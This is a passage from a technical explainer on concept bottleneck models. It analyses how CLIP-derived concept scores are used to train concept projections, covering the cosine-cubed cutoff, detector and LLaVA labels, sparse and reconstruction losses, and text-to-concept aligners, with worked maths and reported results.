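Let X be a standardised output and Y the standardised CLIP score for the same concept, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Over many images, the similarity approaches $E[X^3Y^3]/E[X^6]$. One can write Y as $rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. Expanding $Y^3$ gives four terms, and the two with odd powers of Z average to zero. With $E[X^4] = 3$ and $E[X^6] = 15$, this leaves

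$$E[X^3Y^3] = r^3\,E[X^6] + 3r(1-r^2)\,E[X^4]\,E[Z^2] = 15r^3 + 9r(1-r^2) = 9r + 6r^3.$$

Dividing by 15 gives

$$\text{sim} = 0.6\,r + 0.4\,r^3.$$

Setting this equal to 0.45 gives r ≈ 0.60. The weakest output that passes is therefore fairly loosely related to CLIP's scores, sharing about 36% of its variance with them. At this correlation, about 31% of the images in the top 5% for the output are also in the top 5% for CLIP, compared with 5% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of 0.8 would give a similarity of 0.68.

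The conversion can be badly off for rare concepts, because their scores are far from normally distributed. In the earlier example, 50 out of 50,000 images show stripes, and the CLIP scores average 0.25 for those and 0.15 for the rest. Suppose the scores in both groups have a random spread of 0.015, and an output separates the groups equally well but with random variation independent of CLIP's. The correlation between the output and the CLIP scores is then only 0.04, since almost all of the variation is random. The cosine-cubed similarity is about 0.74, because the 50 striped images supply almost nine tenths of the squared length after cubing.

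For a rare and distinctive concept, a similarity above 0.45 mostly means that the output and CLIP agree about a small number of images. This is arguably what we want from a stripe detector. But the final layer also uses moderate scores, which the cutoff barely tests. A human check of a neuron's top images has the same limitation.

### The objective as a way of naming neurons

Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated their objective by using it as the similarity function in CLIP-Dissect and repeating the test on the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. They averaged the results over four sets of probe images: CIFAR-100, Broden, ImageNet validation images, and the last two combined.

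| Similarity function | Average correct | Can be trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 10.4% | Yes |
| Cosine-cubed | 63.3% | Yes |
| Soft WPMI | 76.8% | No |

Soft WPMI works best for naming neurons, but Oikarinen and colleagues could not train with it because it is not differentiable. Its weights depend on how the images rank, and a tiny change to $W_c$ usually does not change the ranking, so the optimiser has no direction in which to improve $W_c$.

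Using cosine-cubed similarity instead of soft WPMI lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the probe images. Cosine-cubed similarity got 87.4% right with ImageNet validation images, 49.4% with Broden images and 31.0% with CIFAR-100 images, which is about 8, 21 and 15 points below soft WPMI. When Oikarinen and colleagues used the 20,000 common words as the concept list and measured how close in meaning each label was to the true class name, both functions scored 0.45 and plain cosine scored 0.26.

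In the same test, another class's column matched the neuron better than the correct class's column did in more than a third of cases on average. The 0.45 filter can miss this kind of mismatch because it compares each trained output only with its own column. An output for "striped" could pass with a similarity of 0.6 while matching "zebra" at 0.7. Trained outputs should be less prone to this than the classifier's neurons, because they are trained directly to match CLIP's columns. Running CLIP-Dissect on the finished outputs would show whether it assigns each one its intended concept.

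### Which concepts fail the cutoff

For CIFAR-10, Oikarinen and colleagues list what each filter removed from a newly generated set of 177 concepts. The filters applied before training left 147, and the cutoff then removed five: "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel".

Most of these make sense, since CIFAR-10 has no class for beds, mugs or houses. CLIP still scores every image for "a bed", but the scores presumably vary in ways that a weighted sum of features can't reproduce well. Without any filters, the CIFAR-10 model gave "bed" a small positive weight for the class "automobile".

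The low similarity for "a wheel" is harder to explain, because CIFAR-10 contains many cars and trucks. The related concept "four wheels" was kept and became one of the two most important concepts for "automobile". A low similarity can mean that the backbone lacks the information or that CLIP's scores for the phrase are mostly noise on such small images. Here the backbone is a CLIP model and has enough information for "four wheels", so noisy scores seem the more likely cause.

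The cutoff removes about 2% of concepts on ImageNet. Switching it off raised the number of concepts from 4,380 to 4,462. Accuracy was 71.89% with the cutoff and 71.88% without it.

The 98% could mean that an ImageNet classifier represents nearly everything on GPT-3's list. But the backbone learned to separate 1,000 classes, and CLIP's score for a concept probably varies a lot between classes. An output could also reach a decent similarity by recognising the class and returning roughly that class's average CLIP score for the concept. Such an output for "a green color" would be high for every grasshopper, including the brown ones. The validation images would not expose this, because they come from the same classes.

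Later papers don't always keep the filters. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) set both the CLIP cutoff and the 0.45 cutoff to zero for its label-free baseline. Results for such baselines therefore include concepts the original method would have removed.

### Wrong scores on individual images

A concept that passes the cutoff can still get a wrong score on a particular image. Oikarinen and colleagues sort their ImageNet model's mistakes into four categories: wrong or ambiguous class labels, missing concepts, incorrect concept activations, and bad weights in the final layer. The third category concerns the projection. In their example, the model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. The score for "a hat" was 2.70, far above average, and setting it to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer".

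They say they can't easily fix the cause of such errors, because the network below the concept scores is mostly a black box. The error could come from the backbone, if its features for strainers and bonnets are similar, or from CLIP, if CLIP gives strainers high hat scores and the projection learned to copy them. Comparing the output with CLIP's score for the same image would be a first step towards finding the source. A low CLIP score would point to the backbone or the linear fit.

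Oikarinen and colleagues added a human study in June 2023, after the conference version of the paper. For each of the ImageNet model's 4,505 outputs, three paid raters looked at the ten highest-scoring images and rated from 1 to 5 whether the concept described them. The study compared these outputs with the 2,048 neurons of the backbone's feature vector, which were named using CLIP-Dissect.

| | Average rating | Agree or strongly agree |
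|---|---|---|
| Trained concept outputs | 3.91 | 76.4% |
| Existing neurons, named by CLIP-Dissect | 3.65 | 65.2% |

Four of the paper's authors repeated the exercise on a subset without knowing which model was which. Their ratings were lower overall, but the gap was similar (3.66 against 3.30). Training new outputs therefore seems to help, though by only about a quarter to a third of a point. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained outputs because CLIP-Dissect may choose any word that suits a neuron, while each output must match a concept fixed in advance. But it also helps them that the ten highest images are the ones cosine-cubed similarity gives the most weight to.

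Concept scores can also be unstable. In *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the images or to the wording of the concepts changed the ranking of concepts in label-free models. They measured how much the top concepts changed, with lower scores meaning greater stability. With altered images, ordinary label-free models scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on four datasets. Retraining the projection with extra losses that penalise instability reduced the scores to about 0.01 or less, and accuracy stayed within half a point.

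Stability is useful because an explanation that changes when nothing visible has changed is hard to trust. But a stable score can still be wrong. For example, the "boat" projection that responds to water could be perfectly stable.

### The method's dependence on CLIP

Oikarinen and colleagues state that their method works best in domains where CLIP performs well. They expect it to do less well on small datasets that require specialist knowledge, such as medical ones. If concept labels exist for such datasets, they recommend methods that use them, including the original concept bottleneck models.

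The 0.45 cutoff does not detect such cases, because it measures agreement with CLIP. Suppose an output has a correlation of 0.6 with CLIP's scores, which have a correlation of 0.7 with the true presence of the concept. The output's correlation with the truth could then lie anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.99. The high end would require the backbone to represent the concept much better than CLIP does, and the low end would require the output to share mainly CLIP's mistakes. If the output is related to the truth only through CLIP's scores, the correlation is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

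Which case applies depends partly on the kind of errors CLIP makes. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random errors in a teacher's labels can cancel out during training, while consistent errors, such as always predicting "sky" and "clouds" together, make the projection unfaithful to the concept. More training images would reduce the effect of the random errors, but the projection would only learn the consistent errors more precisely.

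## Other training targets and losses for the concept projection

Cosine-cubed similarity uses only part of the information in a column of P. Other methods change the loss, and some also take their labels from a different teacher. These choices determine how readers can interpret the resulting score.

| Labels and loss | What the output keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores, cosine-cubed similarity | Which images score far from average | Scale, and most differences among middling images |
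| CLIP scores, mean squared error | Scale and average | Any emphasis on the strongest images |
| Yes/no labels, binary cross-entropy | Presence or absence | How strong the evidence is |
| Image–concept pairs, contrastive loss | Which concept fits an image best | The absolute level of the scores |
| CLIP's class similarities, reconstruction loss | How CLIP compares classes for each image | Any tie between an output and its concept |

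### Matching the size of CLIP's scores

The simplest alternative keeps CLIP's scores as the target and penalises squared differences:

$$L_C = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(s_{ik} - P_{ik}\big)^2,$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the output for concept k on image i. If each output also has an offset, the lowest error it can reach is $\text{Var}(P_{:,k})(1-r^2)$, where r is the highest correlation with CLIP's scores that any weighted sum of the features achieves. Squared error therefore selects the same weights as ordinary correlation, apart from their scale. After rescaling, it can't tell Output A from Output B in the six-image example from the previous section, since both have the same correlation with CLIP's "striped" scores.

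The advantage is that the output is on the same scale as CLIP similarity, so 0.24 means a predicted similarity of 0.24. But the predictions vary less than CLIP's scores. At r = 0.6 their spread is only 60% as large, so the highest scores are predicted too low.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use squared error to train a classifier for news articles with photographs. Their concept labels add a large CLIP model's score for the photograph to a sentence encoder's score for the text. The backbone is a smaller CLIP model, which they fine-tune. They also penalise *leakage*, which occurs when a concept score carries information about the class beyond what the concept itself provides:

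$$L_{\text{leak}} = \left[\frac{\hat I(\hat c_k; y) - \hat I(c_k; y)}{H(y)}\right]^2.$$

Here $\hat c_k$ is the output, $c_k$ the label and y the class. $\hat I$ estimates how much a score reduces the uncertainty about the class, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. The loss could help with an output that recognises the class and returns the class's average CLIP score, because such an output reveals more about the class than CLIP's own scores do. However, the labels determine how much information the loss accepts, so if CLIP gives high "boat" scores to empty lakes, the loss accepts the resulting information about lakes.

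### Turning detector boxes into yes/no labels

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replace CLIP's scores with labels from an object detector. They argue that earlier bottleneck models often predict concepts that don't match the image, partly because language models propose concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music". They also criticize these models for leakage, which they link to the modality gap.

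Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class, as in label-free models.
2. For each training image, Grounding DINO looks for the candidates belonging to the image's class. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, meaning that it draws boxes around whatever a text prompt describes. Each box comes with a confidence value.
3. Srivastava and colleagues discard boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less. The label $o_{ik}$ is 1 if image i still has a box for concept k, and 0 otherwise. They delete concepts that have no box in any image.
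4. They train the projection on the frozen feature vector as a multi-label classifier, which makes a separate yes/no prediction for each concept.

The loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{CBL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\Big[o_{ik}\log\sigma(s_{ik}) + (1-o_{ik})\log\big(1-\sigma(s_{ik})\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Because most concepts are absent from most images, Srivastava and colleagues also rescale the loss to compensate for the shortage of positive labels. During training they sometimes crop an image to one of its boxes and keep only that box's concept as the label.

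The six-image example shows how this loss differs from cosine-cubed similarity. Suppose the detector finds stripes only on the zebra. The total cross-entropy loss is 4.5 for Output A and 6.7 for Output B, so A is better, as it is under cosine-cubed similarity. The koala's score of −4 is A's main error under cosine-cubed similarity, but it adds almost nothing to the cross-entropy loss because a strongly negative score is correct for an image without stripes. Two thirds of A's cross-entropy loss comes from the sailing boat, which has a score of 3 and no stripes.

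With cross-entropy and no rescaling, σ(s) also estimates the probability that the detector finds the concept. The rescaling distorts this probability, and Srivastava and colleagues standardise the outputs before the final layer anyway.

In the second step, the detector looks only for concepts on the list for the image's class, so every other concept gets the label 0. If the list for one species of yellow-headed bird includes "yellow head" and the list for another doesn't, images of the second species get a 0 for that concept even though their heads are yellow. The labels therefore contain information about the class, and the projection can partly fit them by recognising groups of classes.

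*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) points out that VLG-CBM uses box locations to produce the labels but not to predict the concepts. The projection still gets one feature vector for the whole image, so it can base its "beak" score on the background.

### The evidence for detector labels

Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector's labels against the bird attributes in CUB. At the threshold they use, recall averaged 0.97 and precision 0.72, so for a typical concept the detector found nearly all true cases, but about 28% of its positive labels were wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.87 and left precision at about 0.71, so the detector's confidence did little to separate correct boxes from incorrect ones.

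They did not report the same check for CLIP's scores, which would have tested their first complaint most directly. Their evidence against CLIP is that, in a label-free model for birds, 23.1% of the five largest contributions to each decision came from the absence of a concept, such as "NOT dark wingtips", compared with 0.56% for VLG-CBM. Explanations based on absent concepts are less informative, but they can still be true.

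They also asked crowd workers to compare the top five concepts from both models for 200 images, with three workers per image. The average rating was 3.33, on a scale where 3 is a tie and 5 strongly favours VLG-CBM. With 600 ratings, this preference is probably real, though modest.

Accuracy is harder to interpret because of leakage. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on k random projections of a d-dimensional feature vector can approximate any linear classifier $w^\top z + b$ on the original features z, with an expected squared error of at most

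$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k<d,$$

and no error for k ≥ d. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. They therefore compare models that use the same number of concepts per class. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. The table shows accuracy with an NEC of 5.

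| Dataset and backbone | Random projection | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |

VLG-CBM has the highest accuracy in every row, but the first row shows that high accuracy does not imply good concepts. In that row, the backbone already separates the bird species, and five random projections per class beat five label-free concepts by 15 points. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

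The comparison also can't show whether VLG-CBM's lead comes from its labels or its loss, since it changes both. Testing this would require training the same backbone with cross-entropy on thresholded CLIP scores, or with cosine-cubed similarity on the detector's confidences. There appears to be no published comparison of these losses on a non-CLIP backbone with the labels held fixed. Oikarinen and colleagues compared similarity functions only for naming existing neurons. Srivastava and colleagues tested other parts of their method and found that changing the confidence threshold moved accuracy by less than a point, and that cropping added at most about 0.1 points on CUB.

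Other detectors can also supply the yes/no labels, as OWLv2 does in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Schmalwasser and colleagues treat detector boxes, like CLIP's scores, as substitute labels, and include VLG-CBM in their audit. By their argument, the 28% rate of wrong positive labels matters less than whether the errors follow a consistent pattern.

### Asking a generative model

A third source of labels is a generative vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and produces text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses LLaVA to answer yes or no for each concept in each training image, and trains a concept extractor on the answers. If LLaVA gives no usable answer after a second prompt, the label is 0. The answers are binary, so they have the same limits as detector labels.

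The question given to LLaVA in that paper also begins with the image's class. This may help LLaVA, but it also lets the model answer from general knowledge. If the class is "cat", LLaVA may answer "yes" to whiskers even when the cat is facing away. The labels would again describe the class as well as the image.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) tested the quality of such answers with BLIP-2, an older model. It used 11 wordings of the question for each of 64 concepts and counted the "yes" answers. When more than one "yes" was enough for a positive label, recall was 95% but accuracy was only 51%. Requiring more than five raised accuracy to 81% and lowered recall to 77%. BLIP-2 evidently answers "yes" too easily.

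A generative model can also provide graded scores. Before it answers, it assigns a number (a logit) to each possible next word, and the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". *Aperture* (2026) uses these two logits to score concepts in satellite images, where CLIP works poorly. It reports that plain yes/no answers do worse because they produce many ties and treat weak and strong evidence alike. *Aperture* does not train a projection, but its scores could replace CLIP's in any loss that accepts graded scores.

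It isn't clear that LLaVA's scores would be better training targets than CLIP's. In image clustering, *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) found that LLaVA's logits worked better than the scores it wrote out as text, but worse than CLIP, a much smaller model. The two results may reflect different kinds of images.

### Sparse layers on top of CLIP's scores

*Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) trains a layer that recombines CLIP's concept scores. The layer is an M × M matrix W, and its input φ is the image's row of the concept matrix. A final layer $W_F$ turns the outputs Wφ into class scores. Since φ is a linear function of CLIP's image embedding, Wφ amounts to a linear concept projection of CLIP's own features.

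They compare three ways to train W. The first uses the class labels and an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(W_F W \varphi,\, y) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\lVert W\rVert_1\right],$$

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss for the class y. This loss has no term for the concepts. Nothing keeps the "striped" output close to CLIP's "striped" score if another combination classifies the images better.

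The second is the contrastive loss that CLIP itself uses, applied to the layer's outputs. For a batch of B images and B concepts, with $w_k$ as row k of W and $\varphi_k$ as the scores of image k, it is

$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\left(\log\frac{e^{\alpha\langle w_k,\varphi_k\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\langle w_k,\varphi_j\rangle}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha\langle w_k,\varphi_k\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\langle w_j,\varphi_k\rangle}}\right).$$

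The first fraction is large when concept k scores higher on image k than on the other images. The second is large when image k scores higher on concept k than on the other concepts. The loss therefore treats concept k as the only correct concept for image k. Real photographs usually show several concepts, but the loss pushes down the scores of all the others, even those that are visible.

The third, which Semenov and colleagues favour, replaces each exponent $\alpha\langle w,\varphi\rangle$ in the contrastive loss with

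$$\frac{\log(\alpha\langle w,\varphi\rangle) + g}{\tau}, \qquad g = -\log(-\log u),$$

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise g comes from the Gumbel distribution, and the softmax with this noise approximates a random choice of a single concept. The temperature τ controls how close it gets to a single choice. Ignoring the noise, each score is raised to the power 1/τ and divided by the total. Scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give shares of 50%, 33% and 17% when τ = 1, but 98%, 2% and almost nothing when τ = 0.1. Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it, so the strongest concept increasingly takes everything.

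In the last two versions, the class loss trains only the final layer. All three use the same backbone, a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14), so their results are a genuine comparison of losses:

| Loss for the concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 91.2% | 74.9% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 41.3% |
| Class loss with L1 penalty | 85.1% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 74.9% | 40.9% |
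| Contrastive | 84.8% | 68.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 40.2% |

The Gumbel-softmax version is the most accurate on every dataset, although it beats the L1 version by less than a point on ImageNet and Places365. But the table shows only class accuracy. Semenov and colleagues also observe that the contrastive layer's outputs look much like CLIP's original concept scores, while the two more accurate layers produce sparser outputs. The more accurate layers may therefore differ more from CLIP's scores, and without concept labels one can't tell whether the differences correct CLIP's mistakes or mean that the outputs no longer represent the concepts.

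### Preserving CLIP's similarity structure

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes EZPC, a method for explaining CLIP's own zero-shot predictions. EZPC learns a matrix A with one column per concept. It multiplies the image embedding v and each class name's text embedding t by A, and scores the class as $\langle vA, tA\rangle$. This score is a sum with one term per concept, and each term is that concept's contribution.

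Each column of A starts as CLIP's text embedding of its concept. These embeddings form the matrix Φ. A matching loss keeps the d × m entries of A close to Φ, and a reconstruction loss keeps the new class scores close to CLIP's:

$$L = \frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\Phi_{ij})^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{KL}\Big(\text{softmax}(v_iAA^\top T^\top)\,\Big\Vert\,\text{softmax}(v_iT^\top)\Big).$$

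T contains the text embeddings of the class names, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The formula leaves out CLIP's usual factor of 100, so the probabilities are nearly equal across classes. The divergence is then approximately half the variance, across classes, of the difference between the two sets of scores. Minimizing it therefore preserves the size of the gaps between class scores but doesn't penalize a shift that affects all classes equally.

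Ozdemir and colleagues tested each part of the loss on 100 ImageNet classes, training on 80 and holding out 20. The model had to choose among all 100.

| Training of A | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (A = Φ) | 1.3% | 0% |
| Matching loss only | 1.3% | 0% |
| Reconstruction loss only | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| Both losses | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| CLIP itself, for comparison | 68.0% | 70.7% |

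The first two rows are identical because A starts at Φ, where the matching loss is already zero, so training on that loss alone changes nothing. The 1.3% is what a model would score by giving every image the same seen class (1/80). The likely reason is that different concept embeddings have an average cosine of 0.69, so they all share a large common component. This component dominates $\Phi\Phi^\top$, and the class name closest to it scores highest regardless of the image. The reconstruction loss removes this problem by bringing $AA^\top$ closer to a matrix that leaves CLIP's similarities unchanged.

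Adding the matching loss lowers accuracy by about a point, and the argument for it is that it improves interpretability. In Ozdemir and colleagues' examples, the top concepts mostly suited the image with λ = 1, while unrelated ones appeared with λ = 100. There are only a handful of examples, and even at the normal setting, "a pack of dholes" was among the top concepts for the cardinal, a red bird.

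They also report that the trained columns have an average cosine of 0.65 with their original concept embeddings, and take this as a sign that the columns keep their meaning. But this is lower than the 0.69 between two different original concepts. A better test would check whether each trained column is closer to its own concept than to all the others.

Both this method and the sparse layers work on CLIP features (Ozdemir and colleagues also tried SigLIP), so neither shows how its losses would perform on a separate vision model. EZPC could not run on an ordinary ImageNet classifier without changes, because it needs images and class names in one shared space.

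## Text-to-concept: mapping the whole feature vector into CLIP's space

Moayeri and colleagues' method, text-to-concept, gives an ordinary classifier the shared space that EZPC needs. It uses the aligner to translate the classifier's whole feature vector into a CLIP image embedding, which can then be compared with text.

### Fitting the aligner

The training data are pairs of vectors. Moayeri and colleagues run ImageNet's training images through the backbone, which gives f(x), and through the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, which gives an embedding c(x) with 512 entries. They then look for the matrix W and the offset b that minimise the average squared error

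$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert W^\top f(x) + b - c(x)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where D is the set of training images. For a ResNet-50, W has 2,048 rows and 512 columns, or about a million weights. Training uses no class labels and no text. Six passes through the images were enough, although they first had to rescale each backbone's features to a common variance, because some backbones produce such small numbers that limited numerical precision spoils the fit.

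Text-to-concept allows only affine maps because a more flexible map could change what the features mean. A deep network on top of f(x) might learn the concepts itself, and its scores would then be weak evidence about the backbone.

To score a concept, Moayeri and colleagues put its name into several caption templates, encode the captions with CLIP's text encoder and average the results into one vector t. The concept score of an image is the cosine between t and the aligned vector $h(x) = W^\top f(x) + b$. For "red food", the American lobster was among the ImageNet classes with the highest average score, and uncooked lobsters scored lowest within that class. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies the same aligner and loss to the features behind a single decision.

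### R² and retained accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues measure the quality of an aligner on test images in two ways. R² is the share of the variation in the target embedding that the aligner predicts. For one entry j of the embedding it is

$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(c_j(x) - h_j(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(c_j(x) - \bar c_j\big)^2},$$

where $\bar c_j$ is the average of that entry. They tried many pairs of models as source and target, and R² was above 0.6 in many of them. At 0.6, the typical error is still about 63% as large as the typical deviation from the average, since √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

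The other measure, retained accuracy, tests whether the aligned features work in place of the target model's own. It is the accuracy of the target's classification layer on h(x), divided by its accuracy on the target's own features. If the target gets 70% of images right with its own features and 63% with aligned features, the retained accuracy is 90%. Most models had high retained accuracy when the target was CLIP. Features from supervised vision transformers sometimes did better with another model's classification layer than that model's own features did.

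Neither number measures how well the aligner predicts a particular concept score. Suppose that 90% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings lies in directions that separate kinds of objects, and the other 10% lies in the remaining directions. If the aligner predicts the first part with an R² of 0.65 and the second with an R² of 0.15, its overall R² is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6. Yet it would predict scores poorly for a concept whose text vector lies mostly in the remaining directions, as a colour's might.

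### Why alignment out of CLIP works worse

Alignment from CLIP to other models retained much less accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of CLIP's embeddings. A linear map from 512 numbers can only produce outputs in a 512-dimensional slice of the target space. If a ResNet-50's 2,048 features vary in more than 512 independent directions, no choice of weights can remove all the error.

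The size of the embedding is probably only part of the explanation. The same paper reports that feature vectors have a fairly low effective dimension, since many features are close to weighted sums of others, so 512 inputs could be enough. The test may also favour one direction of the mapping. Retained accuracy measures ImageNet classification, and a network trained on ImageNet has features specialised for those 1,000 classes. CLIP's training put less pressure on it to preserve every distinction between those classes.

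The reverse map offers a second way to connect text with a backbone, by sending the text vector t into the backbone's space and comparing it there with f(x). Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues also tried this in *Text2Concept*, a shorter workshop version of the work, and found it less effective. Besides the difference in dimensions, the modality gap is a likely cause, because the reverse map is trained on image embeddings and text embeddings lie in a different region of CLIP's space.

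### A text vector as a direction in the backbone's space

Even without the reverse map, every text vector corresponds to a direction in the backbone's own space. Leaving aside the division by lengths that turns a dot product into a cosine, the concept score is

$$h(x)\cdot t = \big(W^\top f(x) + b\big)\cdot t = f(x)\cdot (Wt) + b\cdot t.$$

The term b·t is the same for every image, so scores differ between images only through the dot product of the feature vector with Wt, which has one weight per backbone feature. For example, if the backbone has three features, CLIP has two dimensions, the rows of W are (0.2, 0.1), (0, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0), and t = (0.6, 0.8), then Wt = (0.20, 0.24, −0.06). Without the b·t term, an image with features (1, 2, 1) scores 0.20 + 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.62. Aligning the features first gives (0.1, 0.7), whose dot product with t is also 0.62.

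Researchers call such a direction a *concept activation vector*. They usually find one by collecting images with and without the concept and training a classifier to separate them. Moayeri and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid collecting these images for each new concept.

The cosine divides each dot product by the length of h(x), which differs between images. When the backbone's features carry little information about an image's CLIP embedding, least squares predicts something close to the average embedding, which is short. If CLIP's embeddings have length 1 and two random images have an average cosine of 0.47, as Liang and colleagues measured, the average embedding has length √0.47 ≈ 0.69. Dividing by the length therefore raises the scores of images that the aligner predicts badly. For example, an image with a dot product of 0.15 and a length of 0.70 gets a cosine of 0.21,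 while one with a dot product of 0.18 and a length of 0.95 gets 0.19, so their order reverses.

### The equivalence with regression on concept scores

Label-free models fit a separate output for each concept, while text-to-concept fits one map for all concepts. The two procedures give identical scores with plain least squares. Let F be the matrix whose i-th row is a 1 (for the offset) followed by the feature vector of image i. Let the rows of Y be CLIP's image embeddings and the columns of T be the concepts' text vectors, all of length 1. The concept matrix is then P = YT.

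Aligning first means regressing Y on F, which gives the coefficients $(F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top Y$. Multiplying the predictions by T turns them into concept scores:

$$\hat P_{\text{align}} = F\,(F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top Y\,T.$$

Regressing directly on the columns of P gives

$$\hat P_{\text{direct}} = F\,(F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top P.$$

The two are equal because P = YT and least-squares predictions are linear in the target, so predicting 512 numbers and then taking a weighted sum is the same as predicting the weighted sum. This also holds with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as long as both regressions use the same strength, because the penalty only adds a constant matrix inside the inverse.

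Before the division by length, an aligned "striped" score is therefore the best linear prediction of CLIP's "striped" score from the backbone's features. The score depends on the teacher no less when the entire space is mapped than when the mapping is trained on P.

The derivation also shows that P contains less information than its size suggests. With ViT-B/16 as the teacher, an ImageNet concept matrix has 4,505 columns, but each image's 4,505 scores are all weighted sums of the same 512 numbers.

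In practice the two methods differ in three respects:

- **Normalisation.** Text-to-concept divides by the length of the aligned vector. Label-free models standardise each output over the training images instead.
- **Loss.** Cosine-cubed similarity is not linear in the target, since the cube of a sum is not the sum of the cubes. No single aligner reproduces its results for every concept, and the aligner lacks its emphasis on the highest-scoring images.
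- **Filtering.** Label-free models drop concepts that fail the 0.45 cutoff. Text-to-concept returns a score for any phrase, including one that the backbone's features can't predict at all.

The missing filter is easy to add. Anyone with saved features and CLIP embeddings for some validation images can compute the correlation between aligned scores and CLIP's scores for a new concept in moments, without further training.

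### Zero-shot tests

Moayeri and colleagues tested the aligned features by zero-shot classification, with class names as the concepts. The backbones had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet, which is roughly 0.3% the size of CLIP's training set. They were compared with the target CLIP model, which had about 80 million parameters.

The best results came from broad categories of ImageNet images. On a task with 17 groups of animals, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards, self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% accuracy, against 6% for guessing. These backbones had learned from images without labels, but the aligner had been trained to match CLIP's embeddings on ImageNet photographs of the same animals. The result shows that the backbones separate the animals well enough for a linear map to find them, and the names come from CLIP.

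Digits were much harder. Most backbones did only slightly better than guessing on handwritten digits and on photographed house numbers. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial images did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the backbones may not encode what distinguishes digits, because ImageNet doesn't require it. Alternatively, the features may contain this information but the aligner may fail to pass it on, because it was fitted on hardly any digits. Training a linear classifier on the same features with labelled digits would distinguish between these explanations.

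On colour recognition, most backbones beat the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors. Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP's vision transformer is less sensitive to colour. The evidence is thin, because the test has only eleven images, each a uniform patch of one colour, so a single image changes the accuracy by nine points. A backbone can in principle beat CLIP this way if the part of CLIP's embedding that it can't predict is also the part that misleads CLIP about colours. Establishing this would take a larger test with ordinary photographs.

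They also compared their aligner, which is trained with squared error, to one trained for classification. The classification aligner keeps CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet class names fixed and trains W and b with cross-entropy on the class labels. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy of the squared-error aligner minus that of the classification aligner, for two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers.

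| Test tasks | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet classes | −1.5% | −8.5% |
| Unrelated (textures, colours, shapes, hair colour, house numbers) | +14.7% | +7.7% |

The classification loss does not penalize losing information that doesn't help separate the 1,000 classes, so it does worse on textures and shapes. Concept scores depend on that kind of information, which is a good argument for squared error. Squared error's disadvantage on the first row is largest for transformers. Moayeri and colleagues think this is because their transformers have fewer features than CLIP has dimensions.

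### Other uses, including a concept bottleneck

Moayeri and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model using RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet images in ten classes with 28 labelled attributes. They aligned the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to CLIP's space, computed the cosine with each attribute's text vector, and trained a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 scores. They used the attribute labels only for evaluation. The model reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a linear layer on the true attributes.

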